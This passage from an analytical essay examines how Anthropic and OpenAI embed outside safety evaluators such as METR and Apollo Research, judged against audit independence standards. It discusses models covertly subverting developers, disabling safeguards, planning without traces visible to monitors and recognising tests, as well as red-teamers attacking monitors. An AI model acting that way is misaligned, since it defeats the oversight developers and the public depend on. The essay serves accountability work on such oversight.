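| First | Enough for a narrowly defined investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can challenge publicly |
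| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

Six METR employees are in the third tier. They have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or, ordinarily, model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories, and METR can object publicly without revealing the withheld information.

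Clubic adds that Anthropic restricts details about its architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies, though it generally tries to share them after an internal review when the matter justifies it. METR's embedded staff are cut off from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it prevents a small team from asking most of its own organisation for help with a difficult finding.

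SecureBio is in the first tier. It has published a pilot review of an earlier risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August report. Anthropic will consider giving it more access and freedom to publish after this review. But readers of a favourable review won't know whether Anthropic would have approved an unfavourable one, and a reviewer who hopes to move up a tier has a reason to be agreeable. This is a poor arrangement for reviewing the danger from chemical and biological weapons, where developers' assurances matter most.

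The third named partner is Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says Faculty will attack models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards, and that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly, although it says pooled or government money would be better. Stanciuc also reports that Accenture is the largest user of Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code.

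Accenture would therefore struggle to meet Anthropic's own definition of independence. An auditor with many clients can still lose some independence if its business depends heavily on one of them. The experiments on outside providers of internal audit found that external auditors trusted these firms less when they also sold the client other services. Accenture also buys from Anthropic, so the business relationship runs in both directions. Anthropic correctly writes that it remains responsible for the safety of its models, but it does not say who will answer for a wrong conclusion by Faculty.

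### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced a first phase with four organisations. According to its post, as quoted by ITPro, assessors will have access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. These include saved versions of models from different stages of training, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documents, and conversations with the staff responsible.

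The four assessors have very different jobs.

| Assessor | What it will do | Closest role in an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Test four claims about whether models secretly work against their developers | Auditor testing management's claims |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment, of monitoring, is planned | Auditor searching for errors that internal checks missed |
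| Transluce | Find gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Reviewer of the company's tests |
| Goodfire | Analyse the inside of models to monitor and debug training | Contractor working for the company |

Under OpenAI's terms, as quoted by thezvi, METR will set its own priorities within a chosen reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. It can sample versions of the model, records of the model's behaviour and the output of OpenAI's monitors, and run its own experiments to bring out bad behaviour. METR will therefore produce new facts as well as analyse OpenAI's, but the two agreed on the run in advance, so a clean result would be little evidence about other runs.

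Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve the models, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. thezvi thinks this looks like contract work, and also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion but Goodfire declined. The refusal may be a sign of independence, but for the purposes of ISA 610, a contractor that helps staff fix a training run is part of the company's controls. A later auditor should therefore treat Goodfire's work like that of an internal red team.

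Apollo Research's terms are the best documented. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that a team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the team will receive relevant code and data and the results of training runs with the available reasoning and rewards, and will be able to question models at intermediate stages. Access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information that is technically infeasible to share, dangerous to security or commercially valuable, but has agreed not to withhold anything merely for being unfavourable.

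Apollo plans to publish two reports describing its methods, conclusions and limits, including the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo calls this right to describe the conditions it works under "meta-transparency". The right is particularly important because Apollo can publish what employees tell it only with OpenAI's attestation or separate proof.

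thezvi and several researchers think that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who says that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages on Slack. Assessors may approach only approved employees. If someone else contacts Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation.

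OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. The lack of standards excuses some awkwardness in a pilot but doesn't explain the approval rule. An employee with a worrying finding would have to reveal that they wanted to talk to assessors before doing so, a few weeks after OpenAI dismissed safety staff who had been in contact with outside evaluators. Under ISA 610, an external auditor considers whether the company restricts what its internal auditors may tell them, and the approval rule is such a restriction.

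### Apollo Research's proposal to test safety claims

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that embedded evaluators organise their work around the developer's own safety claims, verify or falsify those claims, and report publicly. The proposal draws on the practice of independent auditors in other high-stakes industries. It focuses on the risk that models covertly subvert their developers in pursuit of unintended goals.

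Evaluators work inside the company because testing a finished model comes too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a model can do serious harm inside a company long before its release, and that many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. Testing the final model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose earlier in development. Models may also recognise during a final test that they are being tested.

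The pilot at OpenAI applies this approach to four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong evaluations and red-teaming do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that staff could detect the reasoning behind it. These claims improve on a general statement that a model is safe, which is too vague to test. The auditor can also ask which of the developer's internal records support each claim and which could refute it.

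These claims are much easier to falsify than to verify. One genuine transcript of a model disabling a safeguard would refute the claim that no model has attempted subversion during internal use. But suppose the company has records of ten million internal sessions, ten of which contain an attempt. An evaluator who reads 10,000 sessions chosen at random has about a 1 per cent chance of finding any of the ten. The evaluator therefore has to use the company's monitors to pick out suspicious sessions.

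The claim about internal use depends on the monitors being able to detect the reasoning. If Apollo found that models can plan subversion without leaving visible traces, a lack of flagged sessions would mean very little. An evaluator should therefore test detectability first, for instance by planting sessions in which a model subverts a safeguard and counting how many the monitors catch. Apollo's plan has two stages, and publishing a reassuring finding on internal use before the detection work is complete would be a mistake.

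Testing the developer's claims also lets the developer choose what gets tested. A company is unlikely to make a claim it can't defend or one about a danger it has not considered. METR raised a similar problem in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 report, saying the argument missed the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. An evaluator who only checked the company's claims one by one would not have found that gap. Apollo calls its principles a minimal starting point, and METR's power to set its own priorities within a training run is a useful complement to them.

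### Whether a small team can cover a frontier developer

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He said that employee-level access brings an employee-level volume of documents, and that a small team would spend most of its time keeping up with them. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it concedes that the comparison is imperfect. Krell noted that banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure.

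An evaluator can check a company's review of millions of transcripts by reading a random sample. Anthropic's search for incidents flagged 9.2 million transcripts. At five minutes each, six people working 1,800 hours a year would need about 70 years to read them all, but reading 300 would take 25 hours. If an evaluator reads 300 at random and finds that the company's reviewing model judged every one correctly, the model's error rate is probably below 1 per cent. A random sample of 300 is almost as informative for nine million transcripts as for nine thousand.

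Krell described security audits in which two people made real findings in the areas they had time to reach and left the rest unreviewed. Sampling and more careful statistics don't help with areas that nobody examined. Apollo's six people have four months for four claims, or about six person-months each. A team that size can handle a few questions well, so its report should list the areas it did not examine as well as those it did.

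In the same collection of comments, John Strand, owner of the security firm Black Hills Information Security, welcomed Anthropic's decision as the kind of oversight people had been asking for. Darin Fredde of Ridge Security compared it to showing a reviewer how someone reached the answers as well as the finished homework. All these commentators work for security companies that could benefit from more outside testing, but Krell's criticism doesn't serve that interest, since he argued that one well-publicised engagement proves little.

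The exercise at OpenAI is the best evidence against the objection about team size, because two researchers found important vulnerabilities there in three weeks. However, they were trying to break a system and needed only one success. A small team is well suited to refuting a developer's claim but poorly suited to giving the public a general assurance about the company. Six people with company badges could easily give the impression that they were providing that assurance.

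### Who sets the terms, and what dependence does to evaluators

Developers choose their evaluators, decide what they may see and, at the lower tiers, approve what they publish. CNA, citing an earlier Reuters report, says Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over publication because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Tomek Korbak, one of the dismissed OpenAI employees, wrote that embedded auditing only works if auditors get employee-level access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". Korbak has a dispute with the company, but a financial auditor would also object to a client deciding what the auditor could see.

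The terms for outside evaluators have improved quickly, partly through negotiation. The researchers who attacked OpenAI's monitors in July could not disclose the company's redactions. Three months later, METR's agreement with Anthropic let METR challenge redactions in public. A person familiar with those talks told Reuters that Anthropic had become more open as they went on. The day before the agreement became public, METR had proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Evaluators with a good reputation evidently have some bargaining power, because a developer that wants credibility needs them to accept its terms. But no law yet prevents a developer from offering worse terms to a less demanding evaluator.

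Evaluators also come to depend on the companies. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, but AI companies give it access and computing credits that it uses in its research. A commenter on the Frontier Risk Report argued that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. METR's account of the unflattering claims it left out supports this view.

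Although METR depends on its partners, it has published major findings that they can't have welcomed. In May it called Anthropic's evidence on automated research inadequate. In November, shortly before the company's planned stock-market listing, it found that Anthropic had understated how much its research had accelerated. METR's dependence is more likely to affect smaller choices, such as which redactions to contest, most of which readers can't see.

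Paying evaluators from a common fund or public money would weaken the company's influence over them, as Anthropic suggests in the case of Accenture. They would still depend on the company for access, as METR does, unless they had a legal right to it. The Illinois bill gives that right to the auditors it requires from 2028.

### Whether embedding reduces reliance on internal work

An embedded evaluator can rely much less on a developer's conclusions. An evaluator with access to raw training records doesn't have to accept a summary of them, and can ask for tests while the model still exists in the relevant form. In the November study, for example, METR reached a different view of Anthropic's acceleration from the one in the company's public report. An evaluator who is present during a test can also see how hard the engineers try to bring out a model's abilities, which may not be clear from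 the records.

But embedding increases an evaluator's dependence on the developer's systems. METR and Redwood worked on OpenAI's devices, and METR's staff at Anthropic use Anthropic's. Embedded teams find evidence with the company's search tools, learn what it means from its staff and often start from its monitors' alerts. If those monitors miss a kind of bad behaviour, an evaluator who follows the alerts will miss it too, and may be more confident than an outsider after seeing so much. In the trial arithmetic, the developer and the auditor share this flaw, and longer access doesn't remove it.

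METR's planned work on OpenAI's largest training run could deal with part of this problem, because it covers failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. The evaluator should examine a random sample of records as well as the flagged ones. If the random sample contains misconduct that wasn't flagged, the evaluator can estimate how much the monitors miss. An evaluator should also keep some tests on its own equipment, or at least store the questions and results where the developer can't read them.

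Working inside the company also makes evaluators part of its routine work. OpenAI said that METR's and Redwood's findings had helped to strengthen its safeguards. If the same researchers later assessed those safeguards, they would be judging repairs based on their own advice, and the experiment by Pike and colleagues suggests that they would check the repairs less. METR already separates its embedded staff from other teams, so it could assign different people to the second assessment.

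From 2028, an auditor in Illinois may have to decide how to use an embedded evaluator's report. Goodfire's work for OpenAI's researchers would count as internal work, and a first-tier review that the developer approved before publication would deserve little more weight. METR's assessments at Anthropic are stronger evidence because METR decided its own conclusions and Anthropic could not veto them. The auditor should still check the work before using it, which is impossible from a heavily redacted report. If the auditor's right to unredacted documents under the Illinois bill covers the evidence behind METR's report, the auditor would be the first person outside both organisations able to check whether that evidence supports METR's conclusions.
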